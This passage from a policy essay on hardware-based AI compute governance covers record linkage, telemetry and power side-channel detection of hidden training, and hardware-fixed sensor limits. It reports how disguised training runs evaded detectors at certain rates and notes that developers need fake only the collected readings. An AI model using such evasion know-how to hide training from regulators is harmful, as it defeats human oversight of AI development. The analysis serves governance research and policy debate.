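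Officials can use other people's records to learn more about a workload without any change to the chip. If they have outside information s(w) about the workload, they can act on the pair (f(w), s(w)). Ansari lists several sources of such information. Cloud companies' billing records show how many hours a customer used which chips, identity checks can cover a customer's ultimate owners and stated purpose, and a proposed registry would follow each chip from factory to destruction.

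Suppose that a chip reports its serial number and that it has performed 10^20 operations. The registry places the chip in a data centre in Malaysia, and the data centre's invoices show that Birch was renting it that day. An official could work out how much computing Birch did only by combining these records. If Birch also told the data centre that it was training a medical model, the official would know something about the content too. A chip designer can't prevent this, but a law could forbid officials to combine the records, as Germany's toll law forbids using lorry data for anything but tolls. Alternatively, different bodies could hold the records.

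### Identifying work from power and other readings

A sensor that never reads the data may still reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. For example, training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as running the finished model, because adjusting the parameters takes extra computation.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether routine readings are enough to detect training. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, during about 1,400 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the software on each disguise after fitting it to data from only the others. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, but it detected only 43–87% of training under the hardest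 disguises, which exploited knowledge of how the detector worked. It detected at least 99.6% of training disguised across several chips, which is the more relevant case for a frontier model.

These results assume that the chip's owner can't forge the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that assumption in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell apart training, running finished AI models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, and an extra test raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. They used only one chip,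 and a regulator using this method would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Results since then are encouraging for a regulator, but an accurate classifier can still raise many false alarms. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, the software flagged 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If a data centre ran 100 training jobs and 10,000 others and checked each once, those rates would produce about 99 correct alarms and 306 false ones. An alarm could reasonably prompt an inspection, but a chip that shut down automatically after each alarm would mostly stop work that wasn't training.

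Rahman and Tajdari fairly describe their readings as preserving privacy, since they reveal no training data or model weights. But the readings could be used to enforce more rules than a count could. For example, a government might use them to keep AI chips from mining cryptocurrency, which NVIDIA's limiter recognised in 2021 from the memory traffic that mining produces.

Finer measurements can reveal more about the models and data on a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered models' structure and weights from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model handled it. Avoiding the manufacturer's counters wouldn't solve the problem. Saleh K. (2026) found in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that timing and memory measurements reveal patterns of use even without trusted firmware.

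A deliberately slow sensor might limit what a mechanism can observe. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their detector worked almost as well with about 39,000. A regulator could therefore install a probe that physically can't record faster than that, though someone would still have to test what else the slower signal reveals. A probe on a power cable also can't switch the chip off, so a government that wanted to act on its readings would need people to do it.

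Narrow sensors are easier to evade, which is a serious drawback. A developer who wants to hide a training run has to fake only the readings that the regulator collects. Rahman and Tajdari strengthened their detector partly by extracting more information from the readings, and they recommend adding measurements of the whole cluster and building. Each addition would close a loophole for hidden training, which defeats the purpose of a cap, but it would also let the system distinguish more workloads and so enforce more rules unrelated to the cap. A series of individually reasonable requests could easily erode a limit on observation this way.

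### Fixing the limit in hardware

The firmest limit would be to wire the monitoring circuit to the operation counter but not to the chip's memory or network, and to make its logic permanent. No signature could then make it read training data. A government that wanted it to do so would have to wait years for new chips to replace the old ones.

Mistakes in a permanent circuit also can't be fixed. If the circuit counted only operations on 16-bit numbers, it would miss the work of developers who switched to shorter ones. If an owner found a way to reset the counter, nobody could repair the chips already sold. Ansari gives the example of cryptography built into hardware. If the method becomes insecure, people have to replace the hardware. CNAS wants adjustable bandwidth limits so that the rules can keep up with new ways of developing AI. O'Gara and colleagues argue for flexible mechanisms because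 researchers today can't anticipate every policy that might need them. That is a good argument if future policies are wise, but a mechanism that can serve unanticipated policies is also open to function creep.

A compromise is to allow updates to everything except the sensor. The manufacturer could change the cap, repair the software that checks licences or replace a compromised key, but it could not give the circuit anything new to read. In the example of Alder and Birch, a chip that could detect only total computation and its own identity could enforce only eight rules, however many updates it received. Fuses could also let the manufacturer permanently disconnect a sensor that proved too revealing, but not connect another.

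This compromise would still leave a faulty counter in place until the next generation of chips. Someone who thinks that one unauthorised training run could cause a catastrophe may not accept several years with a broken cap, and would want the whole mechanism to be updatable. Someone more worried about what governments would do with a general-purpose monitor in every AI chip has good reason to accept a cap that might fail. The choice depends on whether a failed cap or a misused monitor would do harm that is harder to reverse, and engineers can't settle that by improving the sensor.
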